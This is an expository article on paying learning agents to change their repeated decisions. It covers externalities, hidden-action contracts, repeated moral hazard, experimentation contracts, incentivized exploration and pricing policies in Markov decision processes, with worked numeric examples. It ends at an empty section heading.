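# Paying a learning agent to change its behaviour: when incentives are worth their cost in repeated decisions

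## The problem and the arithmetic of a worthwhile payment

Suppose a landlord pays the heating bill for a flat and the tenant sets the thermostat. The tenant pays nothing extra for more heat, so the flat tends to be hotter than it would be if the tenant paid the bill. The landlord could offer the tenant money to turn the heating down, but would need to know whether the offer is worth making and how large it should be. This is an example of a general problem in economics, game theory and computer science, in which one party bears the costs of another's repeated decisions and can pay the other to decide differently.

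The principal bears the costs and may offer payments to the agent, who chooses the actions. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) uses the landlord and tenant as its first example and adds an insurance company that covers its customers' medical bills. The default action is what the agent does when no payment is offered, which for the tenant is the warm setting. The target action is the one the principal wants to induce, in this case a cooler setting.

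The economist Dylan Brewer estimated that American tenants whose landlords pay for heat use an extra $590 million of it a year, and that the resulting pollution costs a further $246 million, according to Georgia Tech's *Landlord-pay Rental Units Cost US Economy $836 Million Per Year*. Levinson and Niemann (2004) had earlier found a smaller effect, with tenants keeping their homes one to three degrees Fahrenheit warmer in winter while they were out. Brewer does not recommend a policy of billing tenants directly, because separate meters cost money and a tenant on a fixed income may be better off with a landlord who bears the risk of a cold winter. Paying tenants to turn the heating down instead would leave the lease unchanged.

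Tenants choose a setting every day, and there are two standard ways to model repeated choices. The simpler is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. In each round, the chooser picks one of several options without knowing their average rewards, and sees only the reward from the option picked. A tenant in a new flat faces a bandit problem when trying different settings to find the most comfortable one.

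A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds circumstances that carry over from one round to the next. In each round the system is in some state. The agent takes an action, collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with known probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A flat that went cold overnight is in a different state from one that stayed warm, and the same setting feels different in each. The value V(s) of being in state s, if the agent chooses well from then on, satisfies the Bellman equation:

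V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward of action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next round relative to this one. An agent in an MDP therefore weighs a payment against all the consequences of accepting it, including the state it will be in next round.

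Regret measures how well a sequence of choices went. It is the total shortfall against some stated benchmark, and in a bandit problem the usual benchmark is the best single option, played throughout:

regret after T rounds = T · (average reward of the best option) − (expected total reward of the options chosen)

If the best setting is worth 8 an evening to the tenant, and the tenant spends 20 evenings out of 100 on a setting worth 5, the tenant's regret is 60. Regret counts only the tenant's own losses, so a tenant who finds the hottest setting most comfortable and picks it every night has no regret, whatever the landlord's bill. Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*. When the agent's favourite action differs from the one that is best for both parties together, and no payments are possible, an agent whose average regret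 goes to zero causes a joint loss that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Agents also differ in how far ahead they look. A myopic agent maximises its payoff in the current round and ignores how its choice affects later offers, while a farsighted agent maximises its total payoff over all remaining rounds. The two behave alike when there is only one round, so the arithmetic starts with that case.

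### The price of an action

Write v(a) for the agent's payoff from action a when there is no payment. To get action a, the principal must make up the difference between a and the best thing the agent could do instead. The price of an action is therefore

t(a) = [the largest v(a′) over all actions a′] − v(a)

and it is the smallest payment that makes the agent choose a over its best alternative. At exactly this payment the agent is indifferent, and theorists usually assume that it then does what the principal wants. A penny more removes the doubt. The default action has a price of zero, so money paid for it is a gift.

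Suppose heating a flat costs the landlord 10 a month at the warm setting and 4 at a cooler one, a saving of 6. One tenant would need 3 a month to make up exactly for the discomfort of the cooler flat. Paying that tenant 3 brings the landlord's total cost down from 10 to 7. Another tenant would need 7, which would bring the total to 11, so the landlord would do better to keep the flat warm.

The rule in these two cases is general as long as the principal can see the action and knows what the agent wants. Let u(a) be the principal's payoff from action a before any payment, and call the default action d. Paying for a is profitable when u(a) − t(a) is greater than u(d). Since t(a) equals v(d) − v(a), a line of rearrangement turns this into

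u(a) + v(a) > u(d) + v(d)

The sum on each side is the joint surplus, the two parties' combined payoffs, in which payments between them cancel out. So the principal gains from paying exactly when the change of behaviour raises the joint surplus. With the first tenant it rises by 3, a saving of 6 less a discomfort of 3, while with the second it falls by 1. A selfish landlord who calculates correctly will therefore pay for a cooler flat only if the landlord's saving is larger than the tenant's loss.

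Scheid and colleagues state that the principal can earn the largest possible joint surplus this way, minus the best payoff the agent could get alone. The principal collects the whole gain, and the agent is no better off than before. The gain is divided this way because the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the exact price. Any payment between 3 and 6 would leave both the landlord and the first tenant better off, and a tenant who bargains well might get 5.

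A thermostat has more than two settings, so when one target is too expensive, a cheaper one may still be worth paying for. Say an intermediate setting costs the landlord 7, and the second tenant minds it by only 2. Paying 2 to save 3 is worth it, even though paying 7 to save 6 was not. The principal subtracts the price from the saving for each possible target and picks the target with the largest difference.

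The same logic applies to a quantity that varies smoothly. Scheid and colleagues use the example of an upstream firm whose pollution harms a downstream firm by a fixed amount per unit produced. As an illustration, suppose the upstream firm sells each unit for 10, producing q units costs it q²/2, and each unit causes 4 of harm. Without a payment, the firm makes 10 units and earns 50, and the harm is 40. At 6 units it would earn 42 and the harm would be 24. The downstream firm can therefore pay 8 to cover the lost profit and avoid 16 of harm. Paying the upstream firm to stop production altogether would cost 50 and avoid only 40 of harm. The best target is 6 units because each further unit of reduction would cost the upstream firm more than the 4 it saves the downstream firm.

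Reddi and Brunskill call the principal's problem "trivial" when the agent's preferences are known, and computationally it is, since a few subtractions solve it. Their own model also assumes that every alternative action, plus the largest available payment, costs the principal less than the default does. This assumption rules out the tenant who minds the change by 7. It guarantees that some change is worth buying, so the remaining question is how cheaply the principal can buy one.

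The principal's saving has to cover the cost of making the offer and checking compliance, as well as the payment itself. The principal also has to find an action it can observe and pay for that. *Energy Demand Behavior in a Master-Metered Apartment Complex* (Walker, 1979) describes such a scheme in a complex of 176 flats with a single electricity meter, where tenants did not pay for their own use. Tenants received cash for meeting a checklist of energy-saving measures, and the complex cut its electricity use significantly compared with a similar complex. A landlord would also need to know whether the electricity saved was worth more than the cost of the cash payments and inspections.

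### Taxing the harm or bargaining over it

Economists came to this arithmetic through a broader debate about negative externalities, the harms an activity imposes on other people. Pigou gave the older answer in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society. Factory smoke spoils washing and darkens streets for people who have no dealings with the factory owner, so the owner's return exceeds society's, and a self-interested owner will produce too much. The state can correct this by taxing such activities, and can subsidise those that benefit others. Pigou's examples included special taxes on alcohol and a petrol duty that paid for the roads.

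Pigou wrote that when one party to a contract harms the other, as can happen between a landlord and a tenant, they can reduce the harm by changing the contract. Taxes are for harm that reaches outsiders. The heating example includes both kinds. Landlords and tenants could in principle settle Brewer's $590 million of extra heat with a payment between them. His $246 million of pollution damage falls on people outside the lease, and a bargain over the thermostat won't account for their loss unless a tax adds it to the price of fuel.

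Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that restraining people who cause harm also harms them, so whether to restrain them depends on which harm is smaller. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose steers trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him that $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

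The thermostat works in the same way. Suppose the lease gave the landlord control of the heating and made the cooler setting the default, so that a tenant who wanted warmth had to pay for it. Warmth costs the landlord an extra 6. The tenant for whom avoiding the cold is worth 3 will not pay 6, so the flat stays cool. The tenant for whom it is worth 7 will pay, so the flat is warm. The settings are the same as when the tenant held the controls and the landlord paid, so changing who has the right to choose changes who pays whom but not the behaviour.

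Coase wrote no equations and proved no theorem, and the name "Coase theorem" came later. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) gives a short formal proof. The proof assumes that each party knows the other's payoffs and acts to maximise its own, that the payment does not change what either party wants, that nobody demands more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, and that bargaining costs nothing.

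Coase himself distrusted that last assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up terms and check that the other side keeps to them, and he thought the cost of doing all this was often large enough to prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Deryugina and colleagues report Ellingsen and Paltseva's proof that the result holds for one polluter and one victim, but that with more people on either side, the difficulty of coordinating them can prevent an efficient bargain. Deryugina and colleagues also find that many disputes in which a bargain looked feasible end up in court, often because the parties disagree about who had the right in the first place.

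In the cases that matter here, the first assumption to fail is that both sides are fully informed. A study of Danish farmers and waterworks, which Scheid and colleagues discuss, found that bargaining over water pollution fell short of Coase's prediction, partly because each side knew things the other did not. Scheid and colleagues extend Coase's result to parties who have to learn their own payoffs as they go. A landlord who does not know whether the tenant's loss is 3 or 7 cannot calculate the price and has to find it by making offers and seeing which ones the tenant accepts.

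### When the principal sees only results

A second kind of ignorance weakens the rule even when the principal knows the agent's preferences perfectly. Suppose the landlord can read the monthly bill but cannot see the thermostat. A low bill may be due to a considerate tenant or a mild month. This problem is called hidden action, and it means the principal can make payment depend only on results, not on what the agent did. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which each action has a cost to the agent and leads to each possible outcome with some probability. It adds the usual restriction of limited liability, under which payments go only from principal to agent, so the agent never pays a fine.

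A project is worth 10 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Without effort, it succeeds with probability 0.4. Effort costs the agent 1 and raises the probability to 0.6. This adds 2 to the project's expected value, so joint surplus rises by 1. If the principal could observe effort, it would pay the agent 1 to exert effort, and its profit would rise from 4 to 5.

Because effort is hidden, the principal can offer only a bonus, b, for success. The agent expects 0.6b − 1 if it makes the effort and 0.4b if it does not, so effort is worthwhile only if 0.2b is at least 1, which requires a bonus of at least 5. The principal pays a bonus of 5 with probability 0.6, for an expected payment of 3. This leaves it with 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 it earns by paying nothing.

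| | Expected payment | Principal's profit | Agent's payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no effort | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Effort visible, pay 1 for it | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Effort hidden, bonus of 5 for success | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A more complicated payment scheme would not avoid this. Dütting and colleagues describe the general method, a linear program that sets a payment for each outcome. It minimises the expected payment, provided that the agent weakly prefers the target action to every other and no payment is negative. Here the only outcomes are success and failure. Paying for failure would reward the agent for not trying, and the success bonus would have to rise by the same amount. The best payment for failure is therefore zero, and the success bonus remains 5.

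Most of the money goes on successes that would have happened anyway. Over ten projects, the agent's effort raises the number of successes from four to six. The two extra successes bring the principal 20, but the principal cannot tell them from the other four, so it pays 5 for each of the six, or 30 in total. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q, the expected payment is c multiplied by q/(q − p). This factor is 3 in the example. It falls to 1 when the project never succeeds without effort, in which case hidden action costs the principal nothing. It grows very large when effort only slightly raises the chance of success.

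The principal pays for visible effort whenever success is worth more than 5, but pays for hidden effort only when success is worth more than 15. If effort is hidden and success is worth between 5 and 15, the principal rationally declines to pay for it, even though the effort would make the two parties jointly better off.

The result depends on limited liability. If the principal could pay the agent 3 for a success and collect 2 for a failure, the difference between the outcomes would still be 5, so effort would still be worthwhile for the agent, but the expected payment would be only 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. The principal would earn 5, the same as if it could observe effort. But few tenants would agree to be fined because of cold weather, and an agent with no money cannot pay a fine. Dütting and colleagues describe such solutions as trivial but unrealistic, which is why the literature excludes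 them.

Inducing the best action can still be worthwhile when the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three actions, where the most costly one is best for the pair and yields a joint surplus of 4. The cheapest contract that induces it leaves the principal with 3.5 and the agent with 0.5, and the principal still prefers that action to the alternatives. But some actions cannot be induced by any payment for results. This happens when the agent can mix other actions to produce the same distribution of results at a lower cost to itself, because every payment then rewards the mixture just as well as the target action.

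A field experiment with tower blocks came close to this situation. In *A Group Contingency for Electricity Conservation in Master-Metered Apartments*, Slavin, Wodarski and Blackburn (1981) had residents of 166 flats hold meetings and paid them every two weeks for the value of the electricity they saved compared with predicted use. Consumption fell by 6.2 per cent, and by 6.9 per cent in a second group of 255 flats. No one had to watch a thermostat. But an owner who pays residents the full value of the savings loses whatever the scheme costs to run. To profit, the owner must keep part of the savings, which gives residents less reason to save.

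### What repetition adds

The analysis so far covers a single round. When the same choice recurs every month, the principal can learn from each answer. If tenants answer honestly, one who accepts 4 for a cooler flat has a price of at most 4, and one who refuses has a higher price. A low offer that is not worth making for one month can therefore be worth making when a year of months will follow. The principal can also learn from accumulated results. In the project example, an agent who makes the effort succeeds about 60 times in 100, and one who does not succeeds about 40 times. A single failure is almost no evidence about effort, but a long record can be good evidence because luck alone would rarely close that gap.

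The agent's preferences may also change. Reddi and Brunskill mention tenants whose preferred temperature shifts with the seasons, and experience can shift it too. Suppose the tenant who minds the cooler flat by 7 gets used to it after a month and then minds it by only 2. The first month costs the landlord 11 instead of 10, and each later month costs 6. Over ten months the landlord spends 65 instead of 100, even though the one-round rule would have rejected the payment. The tenant could just as easily come to expect the money and want more of it, and then a payment that looked profitable in the first month would be a mistake.

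Repetition gives each side a reason to mislead the other. Suppose the tenant needs 3 in each round to make up for the change, and the landlord first offers 4, then offers 3.5 if the tenant accepts or 5.5 if the tenant refuses. A myopic tenant accepts both offers and gains 1.5 in total. A farsighted tenant refuses the first offer, even though it exceeds 3, and gains 2.5 from the second. Reddi and Brunskill prove that offers which rise after a refusal and fall after an acceptance get honest answers when there is only one round, and they construct a two-round case in which the agent gains by answering dishonestly.

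An agent can also worsen its default behaviour to be paid more for stopping. Coase saw that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment from the farmer, but set the point aside because such manoeuvres come before an agreement and do not affect the final settlement. That is a reasonable answer if they settle once, but if the farmer makes a new offer every year, the cattle-raiser can keep manoeuvring. Pigou recorded a case from Ireland, where courts revised farm rents periodically and tended to go by what the land was producing at the time. Two brothers had split a farm into shares of equal value, and the courts cut the good farmer's rent by 7.5 per cent and the bad farmer's by 17.5 per cent.

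The principal may also be tempted to cut its next offer once an acceptance reveals that the agent would take less. Pigou described a similar problem in English farming. A tenant who improved the land could expect the landlord to raise the rent in response, and could claim compensation for the improvements only by giving up the farm. Tenants who foresaw this invested less in the land than would have been profitable for them and the landlord combined.

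## From the 1980s: long contracts and payment for experimentation

From the 1980s, economists studied principals who, unlike Pigou's landlords, can commit at the start to a contract for the whole relationship. Under such a contract, a payment that would lose money in a single round can be worthwhile.

In the project from the one-round example, effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of a success worth 10 from 0.4 to 0.6. Over three rounds, the principal earns 9 if it offers the one-round bonus of 5 each time, and 12 if it pays nothing.

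The principal could instead commit to a contract that pays the agent 1 for a success in the first round and, after that success, a bonus of 5 for each success in the second and third rounds. A failure in the first round ends all payments. Each later round with a bonus is worth 2 to the agent, so a first success is worth 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, just enough to make the first effort worthwhile. The principal earns 5.4 on average in the first round. Over the other two rounds combined, it earns an average of 6 if the first round succeeded and 8 if it failed, since it then pays nothing. Its expected total is 5.4 + 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.2, slightly more than it earns by never paying.

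The long contract saves money because the later bonuses induce later effort and the prospect of them also provides most of the reward for the first success. But after a first failure the agent makes no further effort, even though the failure was bad luck, and the pair lose 1 of joint surplus in each remaining round. After a first success, the principal would earn 8 instead of 6 by abandoning the contract. An agent who expects this will not work in the first round.

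### A long record and a single number

With many rounds, the principal can pay for effort on trust and track the total number of successes. An agent who always works averages 60 successes in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 5. In 10,000 rounds, the average is 6,000 and the standard deviation is about 49. If the principal accepts totals up to three standard deviations below the average, an agent with average luck can avoid working in almost three-quarters of 100 rounds before the total falls below the limit, but in about 7 per cent of 10,000. Radner (1981) proved in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* that, with enough rounds, such arrangements can bring both parties' average payoffs as close as they like to what they would get if effort were visible. His proof allows each side a small gain from cheating and assumes that neither minds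 waiting for its payoffs.

Real agents usually do mind waiting, and they dislike swings in pay. Rogerson (1985) showed in *Repeated Moral Hazard* that under the best contract for such an agent, a good result this month raises pay in later months too. Suppose the agent's satisfaction from a month's pay is the square root of the amount, and the principal wants to reward a success with 2 extra units of satisfaction. Raising this month's pay from 100 to 144 costs 44, while raising both this month's and next month's pay from 100 to 121 costs 42 in total. Rogerson also found that under the best contract the agent would like to save some of its pay. Savings would cushion the agent against bad results and weaken its reason to work, so the contract works only if the principal can prevent saving.

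A contract that bases pay on all of the agent's past results could become unmanageable, because twelve months of successes and failures can produce 4,096 different records, each of which might call for different pay. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, reduced the record to one number, the promised utility, which is the total payoff the agent expects from the rest of the contract. In the three-round example, it starts at 2, then rises to 5 after a success (including the 1 due immediately) or falls to 0 after a failure.

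One number is enough because an agent deciding whether to work looks only at what will follow success and what will follow failure. Two agents with different histories but the same promise face the same choices, so the cheapest way of keeping the promise to one is also the cheapest for the other. Let w be the current promise, and let w(S) and w(F) be what the agent will receive after a success and after a failure, in pay and further promises together. To induce effort in the project, the principal must satisfy two conditions:

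w = 0.6 · w(S) + 0.4 · w(F) − 1

w(S) − w(F) ≥ 5

The first keeps the promise, and the second makes effort worthwhile. The gap of 5 is the old one-round bonus, but now the principal can fill it with money, with promises or with both. Its own best payoff P(w) then satisfies a Bellman equation like the one for an MDP, with the promise as the state:

P(w) = max { expected result − expected pay + γ · expected P(w′) }

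Here w′ is the promise carried into the next round. The maximum covers all combinations of pay and promises that meet the two conditions, as well as the option of asking for no effort.

Sannikov (2008) solved the continuous-time case in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal-Agent Problem*. The value promised to the agent rises after good results and falls after bad ones until it reaches one of two limits. At zero, the principal has nothing left to take away, and the agent stops working. At the upper limit, the agent is so well off that motivating it costs more than its effort is worth, and it retires on a pension.

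*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) describes growing complexity as the main theme of the economics literature on repeated contracts. It names a 1987 result by Holmström and Milgrom as the most notable case in which a simple contract is enough. In their paper, *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, the principal makes a single payment at the end, equal to a fixed sum plus a constant share of total output.

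Their agent adjusts its effort continuously while output fluctuates at random, and its attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much it has already earned. Every day therefore poses the same problem whatever the record so far, and the same share is best every day. If effort e costs the agent k·e²/2, its aversion to risk is ρ and the variance of the noise is σ², that share is

1 / (1 + ρ · k · σ²)

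With no noise, the agent should receive the whole value of each extra unit, and when ρ·k·σ² equals 1 it should receive half. A constant share rewards each sale equally, so it works better here than a bonus for reaching a target, which gives a salesperson no reason to make another call once they have passed the target or have no hope of reaching it.

### When a failure is also news

The agent in these models knows what its effort can achieve, but an entrepreneur with an untested product doesn't, and each failure makes the product look less promising. Bergemann and Hege (1998) opened this line of research with *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*. In their model, an investor pays for experiments, and the entrepreneur can secretly keep the money instead of running them. They found that the resulting costs can lead the investor to abandon a project too early.

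A small example shows where those costs come from. A project is good with probability 1/2. Effort costs the agent c, and effort on a good project succeeds with probability 1/2. Success is impossible if the project is bad or the agent makes no effort. The agent has at most two rounds to succeed, and the principal can reward success but cannot fine the agent.

An honest first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. If it fails, Bayes' rule for revising a probability on new evidence gives

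probability that the project is good = (1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/3

A second attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1/6, so the agent needs a bonus of 6c to try again. If there were only one round, a bonus of 4c would be enough.

But offering 4c in the first round and 6c in the second will not work. An agent who secretly does nothing in the first round also reports a failure. The principal now thinks the project is good with probability 1/3, while the agent, who has learned nothing, still believes 1/2. The second round is therefore worth 1/4 × 6c − c = c/2 to this agent. An honest agent would only break even in both rounds, so the agent gains by shirking in the first. To prevent this, the principal has to raise the first bonus to 6c, so that an honest first attempt is also worth c/2.

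The agent expects to earn c/2 more than its effort costs. In a single round, hidden action would cost the principal nothing, because success is impossible without effort. All of this rent therefore comes from the agent's private knowledge of whether it really tried.

The rent also shortens the experiment. Let v be the value of a success. A second attempt is worth its cost to the principal and agent together if v is more than 6c. But adding it to the contract raises the principal's expected payment from c to 2.25c and the overall chance of success by only 1/8, so the principal gains only if v is more than 10c. If v is between 6c and 10c, the principal stops after one failure even though the two would do better together with a second attempt.

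Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, study this problem over any number of rounds. Their formula for the bonus in round t is

b(t) = (1 − γ) · c / (β(t) · λ) + γ · b(t + 1)

where β(t) is the belief that the project is good after honest failures in every earlier round, λ is the chance that effort on a good project succeeds, and the last round's bonus is c/(β·λ). With γ equal to 1, the formula gives 6c twice, as in the example. With γ equal to 0.9 the first bonus is 5.8c, because an agent who puts off its attempt also has to wait for the reward.

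If the agent can pay up front, the problem in the example disappears. The principal can charge c/2 for the right to take part, which recovers the rent, and then allow a second attempt whenever it is worth making. Halac and colleagues show that a principal who knows the agent's ability gets the best possible outcome by selling the project this way. They compare such contracts to a company selling seed to a farmer and agreeing in advance on the prices it will pay for the crop.

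An able agent may need to give up sooner than a less able one, since its failures are stronger evidence against the project. If λ were 0.9 instead of 0.5, one honest failure would lower the belief to 1/11, and a second attempt would succeed about 8 per cent of the time, half as often as the less able agent's. When the principal cannot observe ability, it offers a choice of contracts, and the inefficiency returns. The able agent works for the efficient number of rounds, but the principal usually stops the less able one too soon, because a longer contract for that agent would be more tempting to the able one.

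These solutions assume that the principal keeps its promises. *Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) instead analyses what the two sides can sustain in equilibrium. The efficient arrangements concentrate effort at the beginning, when it is most valuable, and then switch to the worst continuation the parties can sustain, so that the agent has less to gain from delaying work.

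### Why the best contract may tolerate failure

In the two-round example, the principal cannot punish a first failure by cutting the second bonus, because the agent would then not try again. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) shows that when the principal wants the agent to try something new, the best contract tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for long-term success.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) turns that model into a game in which a prospector chooses between two mountains in each of two rounds. The first mountain yields 100 gold nuggets half the time. The second has a 35% chance of being rich, in which case it yields 100 nuggets every time; otherwise it never yields any. A prospector who starts on the second mountain and moves to the first only after a failure expects 35 nuggets in the first round and 67.5 in the second.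 The total of 102.5 beats the 100 expected from staying on the first mountain, so exploring is worthwhile even though it usually begins with a failure.

The principal sees only the gold. These are the chances of each record:

| First round, second round | Exploring | Staying on the first mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Success, failure | 0 | 0.25 |
| Failure, success | 0.325 | 0.25 |
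| Failure, failure | 0.325 | 0.25 |

A success followed by a failure proves that the agent did not explore, so the principal should pay nothing for it. Two failures are mild evidence in the agent's favour, but the principal still can't pay much for them, since an agent who did no work would have the same record. *Incentives for Innovation* (Manso, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) describes a pay scheme in which an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, and sometimes even an agent who fails twice does.

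Prospecting costs 0.25 a round on the first mountain and 0.75 on the second. Under ordinary performance pay of a tenth of all the gold, the agent stays on the first mountain, because it expects a net 9.5 from staying and about 9.1 from exploring. If it is paid a tenth of only the second round's gold, it explores, because exploring earns about 5.6 and the best alternative, resting and then using the first mountain, earns 4.75. To get the agent to explore with ordinary performance pay, the principal would have to give up 27 per cent of all the gold.

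### The lemonade-stand experiment

Ederer and Manso tested the prediction with people running a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, participants chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of sugar and lemon. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so people who moved there usually did badly at first.

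Participants were randomly assigned to different pay schemes. The fixed-wage group of 51 received 50 francs (the laboratory's currency) per period, and the performance-pay group of 46 received half of all their profits. The exploration group of 47 received nothing for the first ten periods and half of their profits from the last ten.

| | Fixed wage | Performance pay | Exploration contract |
|---|---|---|---|
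| At the school in the final period | 60% | 40% | over 80% |
| Tried other locations, first ten periods | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| Average profit per period, francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |

The exploration contract produced the highest profits and paid participants the least on average. During the ten unpaid periods, participants on this contract spent more time on their decisions than those on a fixed wage, presumably because what they learned early would earn them money later. Models of repeated effort, including those of Rogerson, Holmström and Milgrom, and Sannikov, would predict idleness in those periods.

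Two further groups had the exploration contract, but the experiment would end after ten periods for anyone whose profits had not reached 800 francs by then. In the second group, people who fell short received 250 francs in compensation. Among those who continued to the end, only 45 per cent of the first group finished at the school, compared with 65 per cent of the second.

A generous contract might also have worked as a hint that exploring was wise. To check, the experimenters showed 70 more people both contracts, and a die roll determined which one applied. Of those given the exploration contract, 69 per cent still ended up at the school, compared with 39 per cent of those on performance pay.

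Ederer and Manso designed the stand to make exploring profitable, so these results don't show whether it is profitable elsewhere. Their gold-prospecting game, which 30 people played under each contract, gives better evidence on this. When the second mountain was rich with probability 0.35, 24 of the 30 explored under the exploration contract and 9 under performance pay, and the principal's expected profit was 91 under the exploration contract instead of 87. When the probability was only 0.05, there was little to discover, and tolerating failure lost the principal money. Most people on the exploration contract stayed at home in the unpaid first round, and the principal earned 59 instead of 76.

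Huang (2025), in *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, registered a plan to repeat the lemonade-stand experiment with a larger sample of at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the study as ongoing in March 2026.

### Agents who will not be there later

The exploration contract works because the explorer is still around to profit from a discovery. Someone choosing a restaurant or a route through traffic may make the choice only once, so that what they learn benefits only strangers. If each round of the gold game had a new prospector, the first would have to give up 15 nuggets to explore, and each later one would gain an expected 17.5 from knowing the result, ignoring the small costs of digging. A principal who cares about everyone's gold should therefore pay the first prospector the 15 nuggets needed to induce exploration,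 even if only one more prospector is coming.

Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2014) worked out how much such payments can achieve in *Incentivizing Exploration*. Their principal faces a bandit problem but has to act through a stream of myopic agents, who all know the results so far. Let b be the principal's spending and ℓ the value it loses, both as shares of what it could earn by choosing the options itself. The limit of what it can guarantee in every such problem is

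√b + √ℓ = √γ

If γ is 0.81, a principal who pays nothing may lose up to 81 per cent of the value. Spending 9 per cent of the value reduces the worst possible loss to 36 per cent, and spending 25 per cent reduces it to 16 per cent, so the first payments reduce the loss most. To keep losses within these limits, the principal lets a random selection of agents choose freely and pays the others to take the option that is best in the long run.

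*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) shows how to encourage experimentation without payments. If only the principal sees earlier results, it can recommend an option without explaining why. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two options whose rewards are drawn once and then stay fixed. The first pays an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first agent takes the first option, which has the higher average reward.

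The principal then recommends the second option to the second agent if the first option's reward was below 0.8. That agent can infer only that the first option's average reward is 0.4, and so expects to lose nothing by following the advice. If the first option's reward was above 0.8, the principal waits and recommends the second option to the third agent. The third agent cannot tell whether the advice is an experiment or reflects the second agent's success, but the chance of a known success is large enough to make the advice worth following, so the principal knows both rewards after three agents.

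The method depends on hiding past results from agents. Chakarov and colleagues consider a case where each agent has an even chance of privately seeing all of them. Once the first option has yielded more than 0.4, an informed agent will refuse to try the second. The principal cannot tell who is informed, so if it makes only recommendations that every agent would accept, no one ever tries the second option and the loss grows with every round. In this example, a principal who sends more general messages instead of recommendations can still get enough exploration, but in other cases no message works.

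The principal can also benefit when agents are unsure of their place in the queue. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) relies on this uncertainty and drops the assumption that the principal knows what agents believe about the options. Its algorithm ensures that no other option would have done noticeably better over all the rounds in which it recommended a given option. An agent who could be in any of those rounds therefore has almost nothing to gain by ignoring the advice. The 113,495th customer can know their position to within about 500 places and still have reason to comply, provided that customers think each option has some chance of being best and rewards change only slowly.

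Payment works even if the agent knows how good the first option is. If the first option paid 0.7, an agent who knows this will try the second for a payment of 0.3. An uninformed agent will accept the same offer, even after working out from its size how good the first option must be.

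## From 2008: paying an agent that plans through a sequence of states

In most of the models so far, the agent faces the same options in every round, whatever it did before. In an MDP, its options depend on its earlier actions, so the payment needed to get the agent to take an action depends on which states it leads to and how far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path gives it 4 in the first round and 1 in the second, while the right path gives it 0 and then 3. The right path also saves the principal 3. A farsighted agent compares the totals, 5 and 3, so it will go right for a payment of 2, and the principal gains 1. A myopic agent compares only the first-round rewards, 4 and 0, so it will go right only for a payment of 4, and the principal would lose 1 by paying it.

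An agent that gives the second round a weight of γ has a price of

(4 + γ · 1) − (0 + γ · 3) = 4 − 2γ

so the principal gains by paying if γ is more than 1/2. Going right raises the joint surplus by 1 with either agent, because the principal saves 3 and the agent gives up 2 over the two rounds. In the one-round case, that would have been enough to make the payment profitable. But the myopic agent wants compensation for the whole 4 it gives up now, and ignores the extra 2 it will collect in the second round. If the principal paid it 4, it would end up with 7 instead of 5.

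### The price of a policy

A policy is a plan that specifies an action for every state. To find the price of a policy, take the agent's V(s) from the Bellman equation, without payments, and let Q(s, a) be what the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

If the principal can see actions and pay for them, it can offer V(s) − Q(s, a) for the target action in each state. At the fork, this is 5 − 3 = 2. With these payments, following the target policy is worth exactly as much to the agent in every state as its default behaviour. No cheaper payments would work, because the agent can always ignore the offers and behave as before.

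The expected cost of getting the agent to follow a target policy is therefore the agent's value from its default behaviour minus its value from the target policy. If the principal and the agent discount later rounds at the same rate, the one-round rule carries over to whole policies. The principal should choose the policy with the highest joint surplus, which it can find by solving an ordinary MDP whose reward is the sum of the two parties' rewards. This assumes that the principal knows what the agent wants, can see what it does and has enough money for the payments.

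### Policy teaching

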